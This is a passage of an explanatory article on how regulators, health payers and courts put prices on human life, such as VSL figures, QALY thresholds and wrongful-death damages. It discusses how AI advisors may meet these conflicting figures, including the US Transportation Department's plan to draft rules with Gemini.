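# How AI decision-support systems should handle conflicting official prices on human life

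## What an official price on life is, and why an AI advisor needs one

An official price on life is any money value that a public body, court, insurer or health payer uses, openly or by implication, for preventing or compensating for a death. A transport ministry needs one to judge whether a crash barrier is worth building, a health service to decide which drugs it can afford, and a court to settle a family's lawsuit over a death caused by a company's negligence. Their values differ, partly because they are pricing different things and partly because they disagree. Officials and companies now give some of this work to artificial intelligence, and software that weighs a cost against a number of deaths also needs a price on life.

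### The value of a statistical life

US regulators mostly use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total a large group would pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one fewer expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* page gives an example. Suppose a researcher asks 100,000 people what they would each pay to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000, and the average answer is $100. If all of them got that reduction, the group could expect one fewer death that year. Together they would pay $100 × 100,000, so the VSL is $10 million. Dividing the average payment by the change in each person's risk ($100 ÷ 0.00001) gives the same result.

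Nobody in the example knows whose death the money would prevent, so the VSL is not a price on a named person. The EPA warns against reading it as what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death. It is also not the amount anyone would accept to die. Someone who pays $100 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 risk of death may well refuse $10 million, or any amount, for certain death, because the rate at which people trade money for tiny risks does not apply to large ones. EPA regulations typically reduce a person's yearly risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000.

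The agency once proposed dropping the name because it causes so much confusion and brings to mind a mugger's "Your money or your life!" The replacement would have expressed the same quantity per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $10 million would become $10 per micro-risk, which sounds much less like a price on a human being, but the underlying data and the resulting benefits would be the same.

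Economists estimate these values mainly from the extra pay that workers get in dangerous jobs and from surveys of how much people would pay to reduce their risk of death. They can also use purchases of smoke detectors and car safety options.

Regulators use the VSL in benefit-cost analysis, which compares all of a decision's gains and losses in money. Executive Order 12866 has long required this analysis for federal rules with an economic impact of $100 million or more. A rule that would cost $90 million and prevent ten deaths, with no other effects, passes at a VSL of $10 million because its benefits come to $100 million. If the VSL is $8 million, the rule fails because its benefits come to only $80 million. As the EPA acknowledges, the test doesn't consider who gains and who loses, and some statutes forbid agencies to apply it at all. The VSL can therefore change the result of the analysis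 without determining what the agency does.

### Life years, QALYs, thresholds and damages

A VSL applies to each death prevented, whatever the person's age, so saving a 30-year-old counts as the same benefit as saving an 80-year-old. Analysts who want to count the years of life gained use a value per life year, which is the price of one extra year of life. The crudest way to calculate it is to divide a VSL by the number of years the people in question would otherwise have left, so $10 million over 40 years gives $250,000 a year. Discounting future years, as economists usually do, gives a higher figure. At $250,000 a year, preventing the death of someone with ten years left is worth $2.5 million rather than $10 million.

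Health payers also adjust for how well people live. They use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is a year of life weighted by the quality of health in it, where full health scores 1 and death scores 0. Four years at a quality of 0.5 make two QALYs, as do two years in full health. A payer can use QALYs to compare a cancer drug that adds months of life with a hip replacement that relieves pain without extending life.

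The cost-effectiveness threshold is the most a health payer will normally spend to gain one QALY. If a treatment costs $90,000 and yields three QALYs, it costs $30,000 per QALY. A payer with a $50,000 threshold would normally fund it, but one with a $20,000 threshold would not.

Compensation for a death is money that a court, insurer or public fund pays to survivors after a specific person has died. If a court counts only lost income, the family of a worker who would have earned $40,000 a year for another 25 years could claim $1 million before deductions, while a pensioner's family might get almost nothing. Neither amount measures what the worker or the pensioner would have paid to be safer.

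Many decisions imply a price on life even when nobody has declared one or thought of one. This implied price is the decision's cost divided by the number of deaths it is expected to prevent. If a city spends $6 million on safer crossings and expects them to prevent two deaths, it acts as though preventing a death is worth at least $3 million. If the council rejects the crossings solely because of their cost, it acts as though preventing a death is worth less than that.

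### How a price gets into an AI advisor

An AI advisor is an AI system that analyses, ranks or recommends while a person or institution makes the decision. Examples include a language model that drafts a regulatory analysis for a civil servant, a program that ranks patients for a transplant committee, and a chatbot that a widow consults about an insurer's offer. A price on life can be entered into the system as a stated parameter, be implied by the quantity an algorithm is built to maximize, or come from a judgment the model makes unprompted.

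A price on life is easiest to see when it is a stated parameter. An analyst gives the system a value of a statistical life (VSL), or tells it to follow the agency's guidance, and the figure appears in the calculation. Human analysts already work this way. *Engaging Economics Researchers to Improve Regulatory Analysis* (Shrader and Mechanick, 2026) describes how US agencies sometimes take an entire benefit-cost analysis almost unchanged from published research, sometimes borrow single parameters from it, and sometimes estimate their own. A reader who dislikes a stated figure can replace it and rerun the calculation.

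The price is harder to see when it is built into what an algorithm optimizes. Suppose a hospital has a program rank patients by the years of life that treatment would add. A patient who would gain 30 years then counts three times as much as one who would gain ten, even though the program uses no dollar values. If the hospital had the program minimize spending instead, survival would affect the ranking only through its effect on spending. Either choice sets a relative price on different people's lives, and the staff who read the ranking cannot change that price by editing a number.

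A language model can also put a price on life without being asked to, and the official it advises may never notice. For example, an official might ask whether a $40 million programme of railway crossings that would prevent five deaths is worth doing. If the model says yes on those facts alone, its answer implies a price of at least $8 million per death prevented. If it says no because of the cost, the implied price is lower.

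Such a price would probably be unstable. Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) points out that a language model's output is partly random, so the same question can get different answers at different times. Models also lean towards what they take the user to believe, and past writing about a policy problem can shape what they write about it now. The price would also be hard to trace to its origin. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that the rules US agencies follow when buying commercial products are ill-suited to making a vendor disclose its training data or model weights.

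### The Department of Transportation and Gemini

The US Department of Transportation writes the safety rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains, and it routinely weighs money against deaths when it does. In January 2026 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported, based on department records and interviews with six staff members, that the department planned to write regulations using its own version of Gemini, Google's language model.

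More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. Attendees recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. They said the presenter also dismissed most of the preamble, where an agency explains and justifies its rule, as "word salad". Someone in the audience suggested a topic, and Gemini produced a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency sets out a rule it intends to make. One staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the regulatory text.

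At a meeting in January, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said a rule should go from idea to a complete draft in 30 days, ready for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal rules. Getting the draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," Zerzan said, according to the meeting notes. "We want good enough." By then the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule, still unpublished, according to a staff member briefed on it.

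Some employees were alarmed, and one called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared it to giving the job to a high school intern. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America pointed to the loss of expert staff across government, which could leave fewer people to catch errors. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, was less critical and thought agencies should try the tools, but with a lot of scepticism. Two top technology officials in the administration doubted that the department was leading anything, and one attributed its claims to marketing.

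Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and an agency must be able to defend any model a rule relies on. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) argues that officials who merely proofread a language model's output may fail that duty, though it concedes that this argument is untested. If Ascher is right, a price on life that came from a model and that no official chose or can explain would be an obvious target for a lawsuit.

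The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has since issued a policy, dated 26 August, that requires a qualified employee to review and validate AI results used for any final action document. The text still has a placeholder, "JULY XX, 2026", where the effective date should be. The policy also requires prompts and outputs to be destroyed automatically after seven days, although staff must first archive any that count as official records. This is in tension with the advice in Ascher's essay on first principles that whoever reviews a model's output should have the prompts in front of them. A reviewer who sees only the finished analysis cannot tell whether the VSL came from an analyst or from the model.

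Other uses have become routine. The department uses AI agents to categorize public comments on proposed rules and detect their sentiment, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest of an August Bloomberg report. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations for repeal and drafts regulatory documents.

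Much less is public about the economic analysis, which uses the price on life. ProPublica's account covers the drafting of rules but not who, or what, would calculate their benefits and costs. The August policy mentions neither rule drafting nor benefit-cost analysis by name, though its validation requirement would cover an analysis in a final action document. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), a public list of the department's AI uses, has a stated period of 1 October to 15 November 2025, which ended before the Gemini demonstration.

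The analysis may not stay separate. As Shrader and Mechanick explain, an agency develops a major rule and its impact analysis at the same time and sends both to the White House for review, so a 30-day timetable for the rule also applies to the analysis. The department also said in the Federal Register (2025) that "rigorous cost-benefit requirements" would support its rulemaking, so it has not exempted itself from the analysis. The deadline and the requirements give analysts a motive to use AI, but they are not evidence that analysts have done so. The department has its own official VSL, which a careful analyst would presumably enter as a stated parameter. Neither the reporting nor the policy establishes whether anyone has had Gemini apply that figure or choose another.

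Outside the department, people are already arguing over whether agencies should use AI for this purpose. Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports the argument that AI could compare more variables and assumptions than human analysts can. Skerry opposes using AI this way, partly because language models invent facts and struggle with long documents, and partly because writing a rule requires value judgments that belong to people. The objection about errors weakens as models improve, but the one about value judgments remains. Even a perfectly accurate model would need a price on life, and its accuracy would not determine which institution's price it should use.

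An AI advisor can respond to conflicting official prices in three ways. It can use the local figure, which is the official price of the body whose setting it works in. It can harmonize, which means applying one price across bodies that use different ones. Or it can show the conflict by telling the user that official prices differ and whether the difference changes the answer.

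## How much government agencies' figures differ

How much the choice between these responses matters depends partly on how far apart the prices are. The biggest US regulators now use almost the same value of a statistical life (VSL), but they put wide ranges around it and leave some deaths out of their calculations. The cost of preventing a death also still varies enormously from one rule to the next.

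### The main US figures

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a VSL of $14.2 million, in 2025 dollars. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has a central figure of $14.1 million for deaths prevented in 2026, according to Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026). The EPA recommends $7.4 million, but that figure is in 2006 dollars and can't be compared directly with the other two. The agency tells analysts to update it to the year of their analysis.

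| Figure | VSL | Dollars of |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 |
| HHS, deaths prevented in 2025 | $14.0 million | 2025 |
| HHS, deaths prevented in 2026 | $14.1 million | 2025 |
| EPA, as published | $7.4 million | 2006 |
| EPA, adjusted for inflation | about $11.8 million | 2025 |
| EPA, adjusted for inflation and income growth | about $13.3 million | 2025 |

Most of the $6.8 million gap between the EPA's published figure and Transportation's arises because the EPA's is in 2006 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 60% between 2006 and 2025, which takes the EPA's $7.4 million to about $11.8 million. Milford's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* reports that the agency has used a similar figure, $12 million, in recent rules. Transportation and HHS also raise their figures as real incomes grow, on the theory that richer people will pay more for safety.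 Real median earnings rose by roughly 12% over the same years, and adjusting the EPA's figure for that growth as well would bring it to about $13.3 million. Inflation therefore accounts for about $4.4 million of the gap and income growth for about $1.4 million. The remaining $1 million or so is 7% of Transportation's figure.

The agencies' figures used to be much further apart. The Congressional Research Service's 2010 report to Congress, *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, shows that Transportation valued a statistical life at $1.5 million in 1990 and was still using $3.0 million at the start of 2008. The EPA's 2000 guidelines had already put the value at $6.1 million in 1999 dollars. In February 2008, Transportation officials called their number "seriously out of date" and nearly doubled it to $5.8 million. A year later, Transportation used $6.0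 million and the EPA nearly $7.9 million. An HHS official knew of no department-wide policy, compared the department to a "holding company" and suggested asking each of its agencies separately.

The agreement between Transportation and HHS at about $14 million is weaker evidence for that figure than it looks, because it does not come from repeated new research. Transportation uses a method it adopted in 2013, and HHS uses a review of studies that gives values in 2013 dollars. Their figures for 2013 were already close, at $9.2 million and $9.0 million. Both departments have since adjusted for inflation and real income growth using nearly the same formula, which added about 55% and kept the figures close.

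HHS also publishes a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million for 2026, a range much wider than any gap between the departments' central figures. A rule that costs $100 million and prevents ten deaths, with no other effects, passes a cost-benefit test at HHS's central estimate of $14.1 million but fails at $6.6 million. An AI advisor following the right department's guidance could therefore reach either answer, depending on which of the three estimates it used.

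### What Circular A-4 leaves open

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees regulatory analysis from the White House, does not recommend a single value of a statistical life (VSL) to agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. OMB's 2003 Circular A-4, which HHS still cites as its technical guidance, notes that most studies put the VSL between roughly $1 million and $10 million. Agencies may choose the methods they think fit the rule, provided they explain the choice and disclose when they use different methods in different rules.

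Agencies' freedom to choose their own figures has produced some odd results. A 2008 consultant's report for the customs service recommended a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $6.3 million, but suggested also trying $12.6 million for terrorism because people may pay more to avoid it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has doubled its value for children. The Food and Drug Administration had no written policy and tended to follow the EPA, although it often used $5 million in the early 2000s.

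OMB's Circular A-4 tells agencies not to adjust the value of a statistical life for age, a position OMB took after a public dispute. In May 2003 the EPA, analysing an air pollution plan called Clear Skies, tried valuing older people's deaths at $2.3 million each and younger people's at $3.7 million. This cut the plan's estimated annual benefits by more than $13 billion. Critics called the approach a "senior death discount", the EPA dropped it, and Congress barred spending on analyses that adjusted for age in this way.

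But the same circular encourages agencies to present a second calculation based on years of life, which makes age a factor again. It calls for a higher value per year for senior citizens without defining the term or stating how much higher. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, an agency values a year at $400,000 for people with 15 years left and at $200,000 for people with 40 years left. The older person's death still counts for less, $6 million compared with $8 million, even though each of the older person's years counts double.

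Agencies following the circular also use two discount rates, 3% and 7%. At 3%, $100 million of benefits arriving in 20 years is worth about $55 million today, and at 7% about $26 million. The higher rate raises the price of a life year, however, because HHS divides the VSL by the discounted years that a 40-year-old can expect to live. Those come to 23.1 years at 3% and 13.7 years at 7%, so a life year is worth $611,000 at the lower rate and $1,030,000 at the higher one. One HHS analyst's price for a life year can therefore be about two-thirds higher than another's, even if both follow the rules and agree on everything else.

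### The EPA's air office against its own guidelines

A single agency can also use different prices at the same time. Beginning in 2004, the EPA's Office of Air and Radiation valued a life at $6.6 million in 2006 dollars, 11% less than the $7.4 million in the agency's guidelines. The EPA had neither changed those guidelines nor sent the lower estimate to outside scientists for review.

In July 2008, the Associated Press drew public attention to a reduction in the value that the Environmental Protection Agency's air office placed on preventing a death. An expert analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service also found this reduction and compared the air office's figures with the water office's. In 2008 dollars, the air office had gone from nearly $8 million to $7 million in most of its rules, while the water office used $9 million in a 2005 rule and $8.5 million in a 2006 rule. For a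 while, the agency valued preventing a death from dirty drinking water at about $2 million more than preventing one from dirty air.

The EPA said the lower value reflected three reviews of VSL studies published since its guidelines. New research is a reasonable basis for changing the figure, but the way the air office combined the reviews was harder to defend. It used the midpoint between the 25th percentile of the estimates in one review and the 75th percentile in another. A co-author of one of the three reviews objected that this "creates the illusion of precision but lacks any scientific basis".

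Senator Barbara Boxer introduced a bill that would have barred the EPA from ever lowering its VSL. It passed committee but never reached a vote of the full Senate. The EPA eventually returned to using the guideline value in all its work, reasoning that applying one reviewed number consistently was the best way to follow its scientific advisers' advice. Between 2004 and that reversal, anyone relying on the guidelines would have had the official value but not the one the air office was using.

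### The EPA stops pricing health gains from cleaner air

The EPA went further than a lower price in January 2026, when it announced that it would stop putting money values on the benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, which are specks small enough to get deep into the lungs (EPA, 2026). The announcement was in an economic analysis of new limits on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines, which run gas-fired power plants. Nitrogen oxides help form both pollutants. The EPA released the analysis on 12 January, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The agency said it would go on counting tons of emissions until it was confident enough in its models to price the effects again.

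The agency gave uncertainty as its reason, arguing that its past analyses had given the public "a false sense of precision". It especially criticized the shortcut of multiplying the tons of pollution avoided by a national average benefit per ton. A ton released upwind of a city harms more people than a ton released in a desert, and a national average doesn't reflect this difference. The agency also doubted that anyone could measure the gains well in places where the air already meets the national standard.

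The EPA's analysis gives dollar figures for the effects on industry but not for those on health. It puts the cost of the stricter limits at $19.4 million through 2032, at a 3% discount rate, and the savings from relaxed limits on some large turbines at $53.2 million to $106 million. The missing health figure would probably have been small for the rule as adopted, because the agency expected it to cut emissions in 2032 by 296 tons at most. It would have mattered more in a comparison with the Biden administration's stricter draft, which would have cut almost 2,700 tons in the same year, according to Reilly (2026), in *Greens take EPA to court over new gas plant standards*.

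Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, answer the agency point by point. The EPA's software already reports a distribution of possible benefits alongside the best estimate. Analysts tested different assumptions about low pollution levels and presented both results when two major studies disagreed about mortality. The National Academies and several panels of EPA advisers had reviewed these methods. Costs are also uncertain, but the turbine analysis discusses that uncertainty in only a few lines, without numbers. Hubbell led the team that built the software and so has both expertise and a stake in the matter, though anyone can check the point about costs against the agency's document. Uncertainty justifies a wide range, but not a blank on only one side, because a blank counts as zero when costs and benefits are added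 up.

Part of the EPA's complaint still holds despite this reply. Susan Dudley, who directs a centre for regulatory studies at George Washington University, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* that the agency did tend to overstate these benefits. Cautious assumptions about risk compound when an analyst makes several in a row. Reducing fine particles accounts for half the measured benefits of all federal regulation, a share Dudley finds hard to believe. Many of the deaths are also among elderly people, to whom the EPA applies the full VSL. But she recommends better estimates and honest ranges, and she too rejects leaving the benefits out.

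The EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, wrote that the agency "will still be considering lives saved when setting pollution limits", and a spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that declining to monetize an effect is different from ignoring it. Officials can indeed weigh effects that have no price. But the EPA's guidance contains a VSL, while its newest air rules include deaths with no price attached, so an AI advisor told to use the agency's own figure could either apply the VSL or leave those deaths unpriced.

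In February 2026 the EPA repealed stricter limits on mercury and other toxic metals from power plants, again without putting a dollar value on the extra pollution. Hart-Curran (2026), in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, compares the analysis of the repeal with the one from 2024, which found $260 million in health benefits from less fine-particle and ozone pollution and $130 million in climate benefits, against $790 million in costs. The new analysis lists $670 million in savings for the industry. Restoring the old values would not have reversed the result here, because the savings exceed the priced losses. Milford reports two more omissions, in a proposal on plants that sterilize equipment with a carcinogenic gas and in a rule on waste incinerators.

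The omission could change the answer for bigger rules. In September 2026 the EPA repealed greenhouse gas limits for power plants. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November, estimates that the health benefits lost through dirtier air are worth more than double the savings the agency estimated. The estimate comes from an outside model and Hubbell is again a co-author, but even if it is somewhat too high, the lost benefits would still exceed the savings.

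On 16 March 2026, the Sierra Club, the American Lung Association and four other groups sued over the turbine rule in the federal appeals court in Washington. According to NRDC's *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life*, they object to the weak limits and the refusal to count health benefits. Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026) reports that the oil and gas industry is also challenging the rule. Several of the environmental groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund, have also petitioned the EPA to reconsider it.

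Courts may not rule on the price of life. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR that courts make the agency consider both benefits and costs but have never told it exactly how (republished by the law firm Bracewell, 2026). Hart-Curran points to a more promising basis for a challenge, that an agency changing a policy must explain why it is disregarding the facts behind the old one. In June the DC Circuit refused to revoke the EPA's 2024 limit on soot (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). That case concerned the agency's power to set the limit and did not address monetary values.

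### Other countries

Official prices differ more when other countries are included. Britain's transport ministry values preventing a road death at roughly £2 million. Australia's Office of Impact Analysis, which checks the federal government's regulatory analyses, recommended A$5.7 million in 2024 dollars. New Zealand's transport agency adopted NZ$12.5 million at 2021 prices. At the exchange rates of those years, the British figure is less than US$3 million, the Australian figure less than US$4 million and the New Zealand figure nearly US$9 million. In 2012, the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, suggested an average of US$3 million for its members, in 2005 dollars, with a range from US$1.5 million to US$4.5 million.

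Income explains part of the difference between countries' figures, since people with more money can pay more for safety. But it can't explain why New Zealand's figure is more than twice Australia's, because Australians are richer. The date of the research seems to matter more. New Zealand spent three decades updating a figure from a survey done around 1990, and the figure more than doubled when the government commissioned a new survey. Britain's figure is still based on surveys from the 1990s. A difference between two countries' figures may therefore reflect when each last surveyed its citizens, and only partly what those citizens want.

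### The studies beneath the figures

In the wage studies behind these figures, economists match thousands of workers to the death rates in their occupations or industries. They then estimate how much extra pay goes with extra danger, after allowing for education, experience, region and other things that affect wages. If jobs with an additional yearly death risk of 1 in 10,000 pay $1,000 more a year, the VSL is $1,000 × 10,000, or $10 million.

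Wage studies use real payments, but they measure what working-age people accept in return for the risk of accidents at work, while a regulator may be dealing with cancer among pensioners. OMB warned in Circular A-4 that workplace values may not suit environmental hazards. A survey can describe the exact risk the regulator cares about, but respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state.

The estimates behind each agency's figure vary widely. The EPA's guideline figure comes from 26 studies published between 1974 and 1991, 21 based on wages and five on surveys. Their estimates run from $0.7 million to $16.3 million in 1997 dollars, a factor of 23. For its 2008 figure, Transportation averaged five studies with results between $2.6 million and $8.5 million. The review behind the HHS values gives a range of $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars, and the department uses the midpoint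 as its central value. Taking the midpoint is reasonable, but the method isn't precise enough to justify the decimal place in "$14.1 million".

Pooling more studies narrows the range only somewhat. Spencer Banzhaf's 2021 working paper, *The Value of Statistical Life: A Meta-Analysis of Meta-Analyses*, combined six earlier reviews and found a central value of $7.0 million, with a 90% interval from $2.4 million to $11.2 million, in 2019 dollars. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2019 was $10.9 million, just below the top of that interval.

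Estimates for older people can be even lower. A working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research puts the VSL at about $1 million at age 67, one-fourteenth of the value HHS would use. Valuing remaining life years instead would still give a much higher figure, about $8 million for someone with 17 years left, using HHS's $611,000 a year and a 3% discount rate. If the low estimate is right, the standard VSL greatly overstates what older people would pay for their own safety, and they make up a large share of those who die from air pollution. But one estimate is weak evidence for so large a cut, and the political objection that ended the senior discount in 2003 would be stronger against this one.

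The economist Peter Dorman makes a more basic objection that many dangerous jobs carry no extra pay at all. Loggers and meatpackers face high risks for modest wages, often because they have few alternatives. Dorman and Hagstrom (1998), in *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited*, found that much of the apparent extra pay for risk reflected differences between industries. After they controlled for these differences, the evidence that non-union workers received any extra pay for risk largely disappeared. If that is right, wages in such jobs reflect the workers' weak bargaining position, and a VSL derived from them does not measure how much anyone values safety.

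Defenders of wage studies reply that a simple comparison of workers hides the extra pay for risk. People who can command high pay tend to accept somewhat less of it in exchange for safer jobs, so dangerous work looks badly paid even if every individual would want more money to do it. *The Value of a Statistical Life: Evidence from Panel Data* (Kniesner, Viscusi and colleagues, 2012) tested this by following the same people as they changed jobs, and got values of about $4 million to $10 million. This method accounts for traits that stay fixed, such as talent, but not for the reasons people change jobs, and a worker who has just been laid off may take any job available. The reply supports the idea that many workers get something for risk, but it leaves a wide range for the amount and barely addresses workers who had no real choice.

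### What rules actually cost per death prevented

Even a perfect value of a statistical life (VSL) would only show how much agencies say is worth spending to prevent a death. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) examines implied prices instead. It uses published estimates to calculate the cost per year of life saved for 587 measures, from vaccines to pollution controls. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 in 1993 dollars, but it was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

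That study is now dated, and many of the measures it covered were proposals that nobody had carried out, so it is a better guide to what the options cost than to what the government spent. In a 1996 follow-up, Tengs and John Graham examined 185 measures and how fully the country had put them into practice. They estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year, roughly doubling the number prevented.

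Two EPA rules from 2024 suggest that the cost of preventing a death still varies widely. In a press release that Hubbell and Krupnick quote, the agency projected that its tighter national soot standard would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and yield up to $46 billion in net benefits, with as much as $77 in benefits for every dollar spent. Those figures imply a cost of about $600 million for that year, or around $135,000 per death prevented. The mercury rule of the same year cost three times as much as its priced health benefits. Even if all of those benefits had come from preventing deaths, which the EPA valued at $12 million each, the rule would have cost about $36 million per death prevented.

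The comparison is rough, and it is unfair to the mercury rule, whose main purpose was to cut toxic metals that the EPA could not price. Still, the EPA issued rules in one year, with a single official VSL, whose implied prices differ by a factor of more than 250. The law explains much of this difference. Without mentioning a price on life, Congress forbids the EPA to weigh costs when it sets national air quality standards and tells it to review what control technology can achieve for toxic pollutants.

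## What health payers, insurers and courts pay

Outside the regulatory agencies, most official prices on life are far below $14 million, and they take different forms. A health payer limits what it will spend on an extra year of good health, a court works out what a family has lost, and an insurer pays what a contract or statute requires.

### Health payers

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether new medicines are worth their cost to the National Health Service in England. For 26 years its standard cost-effectiveness threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). The British government decided to raise the range to £25,000 to £35,000. It confirmed the increase on 1 December 2025, and the new range took effect on 1 April 2026, according to *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*, an analysis by the consultancy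 Maple Health Group. The health minister Baroness Merron told Parliament that the increase was part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States (*Prescription Drugs*, Parallel Parliament, 2026). The new threshold therefore reflects bargaining over drug prices as well as any judgment about what a year of health is worth.

NICE itself uses more than one price. The new range applies to its appraisals of individual medicines and technologies, but not yet to its clinical guidelines. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because drugs for very few patients are hard to develop and test. NICE also does not apply the new range retrospectively, so a medicine it rejected last year at £33,000 per QALY stays rejected unless the manufacturer asks for a new appraisal and has a good reason for one. An AI advisor that has learned "the NICE threshold" as a single number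 could easily apply the wrong threshold.

The United States has no equivalent of NICE. The closest body is the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a private non-profit that publishes what it considers fair prices for new drugs but cannot impose them. ICER's *Value Assessment Framework* (2023) sets its benchmark at $100,000 to $150,000 per QALY. The institute thinks the evidence supports roughly $100,000 and treats $150,000 as a generous upper limit, which leaves room for benefits that a QALY misses. It also shows results at $50,000 and $200,000 for decision-makers who disagree. ICER (2025) kept the $150,000 limit when it updated its methods guide in October.

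The US health department uses a much higher figure when it analyses its own regulations. Kearsley gives a central value of $726,000 per QALY at a 3% discount rate, and $1,205,000 at 7%. The department derives this figure the same way as its price for a life year, but divides the VSL by 19.5 discounted QALYs instead of 23.1 discounted years at the 3% rate.

*What NICE's higher cost-effectiveness threshold means*, a newsletter from the investment bank Leerink, converts NICE's new range to about $33,000 to $47,000. The health department's central figure is five to seven times ICER's and at least 15 times NICE's. Even the department's low estimate, $339,000, is more than twice ICER's upper limit, so uncertainty about the VSL does not eliminate the gap. The gap exists partly because a payer with a limited budget has to consider what other patients would lose.

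### Why Medicare cannot use a QALY threshold

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, cannot legally adopt ICER's threshold. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars the health secretary from using a dollars-per-QALY threshold to decide what Medicare covers or how much it pays. The ban, now in the U.S. Code's *Limitations on certain uses of comparative clinical effectiveness research*, also applies to any similar measure that "discounts the value of a life because of an individual's disability". Medicare has since begun negotiating drug prices, and Membrino, Davies and Anderson note in *Beyond QALYs* that it is not allowed to consider QALYs in those negotiations either.

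Disability-rights groups object to how QALYs are calculated. Suppose a drug gives two people ten more years of life. One is in full health and gains ten QALYs, while the other has a disability that scores 0.6 on the quality scale and gains six. At $100,000 per QALY, a payer would spend up to $1 million on the first person and up to $600,000 on the second. The National Council on Disability, a federal advisory body, argued in a 2019 report that payers who rely on QALYs place a lower value on extending the lives of people with chronic illnesses and disabilities.

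The objection is sound for treatments that extend life, but weaker for those that improve its quality. A drug that raises someone's quality of life from 0.4 to 0.9 for ten years produces five QALYs, but a plain count of life years would show no benefit. To try to capture both kinds of benefit, ICER also reports the "equal value life year", which gives added years the same weight whatever the patient's disability.

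Federal restrictions have since spread beyond Medicare. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024) bars organizations that receive federal health funds from denying or limiting care using any tool that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. In February 2024 the House of Representatives voted 211 to 208 to extend the QALY ban to all federal health programmes. Axios' *House approves ban on disputed measure for valuing treatments* (2024) reports that the Biden administration opposed the bill and that the Democrat Frank Pallone argued it would give drug companies new legal grounds to fight price cuts. Supporters reintroduced the bill in June 2025 as the U.S. Congress' *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025).

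Although the law bans a stated threshold, Medicare still accepts some treatments and refuses others, so its decisions imply prices that nobody publishes and that can differ from one decision to the next. Within the health department, an economist can properly use $726,000 per QALY to analyze a food-safety rule, but a colleague who used any dollar figure per QALY as a cut-off for Medicare coverage would break the law. Whether an AI advisor in the department should use such a figure therefore depends on which of them it is helping.

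### How courts calculate damages for a death

When negligence or other misconduct causes a death, known as a wrongful death, a court starts from the survivors' losses. Suppose a careless truck driver kills a 40-year-old who has a spouse and two children. The victim earned $60,000 a year in pay and benefits after tax and would have worked another 25 years.

The court first subtracts what the victim would have spent on personal needs. If that was a quarter of the income, the family has lost $45,000 a year, or $1,125,000 over the 25 years. The family can invest the money now, so the court reduces the total to its present value. Future pay rises partly offset this reduction. With a net discount rate of 2%, the lost support comes to about $880,000.

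The court then adds the value of the cooking, childcare and repairs that the family must now replace, which comes to about $130,000 at $10,000 a year for 15 years. Most courts also award something for the family's distress and loss of companionship, and for any pain the victim felt before dying. There is no formula for these losses, but if the jury chooses $500,000, the total is about $1.5 million, plus medical and funeral bills.

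The calculation depends on state law. Some states measure what the dependents would have received, as in this example. Others measure what the victim would eventually have left in an estate, which is roughly lifetime income minus expenses. When a child dies, the first method gives almost no economic damages because a child supports nobody, while the second counts decades of future earnings.

In most states, neither method counts the victim's own loss of the rest of their life. If a retired person with no dependents dies instantly, the claim can be worth little more than the cost of the funeral. *Dollars and Death* (Posner and Sunstein, 2004) lists only five states that allowed damages for the loss of life itself: Arkansas, Connecticut, Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico. Their courts mostly leave the amount to the jury and do not explain how to calculate it.

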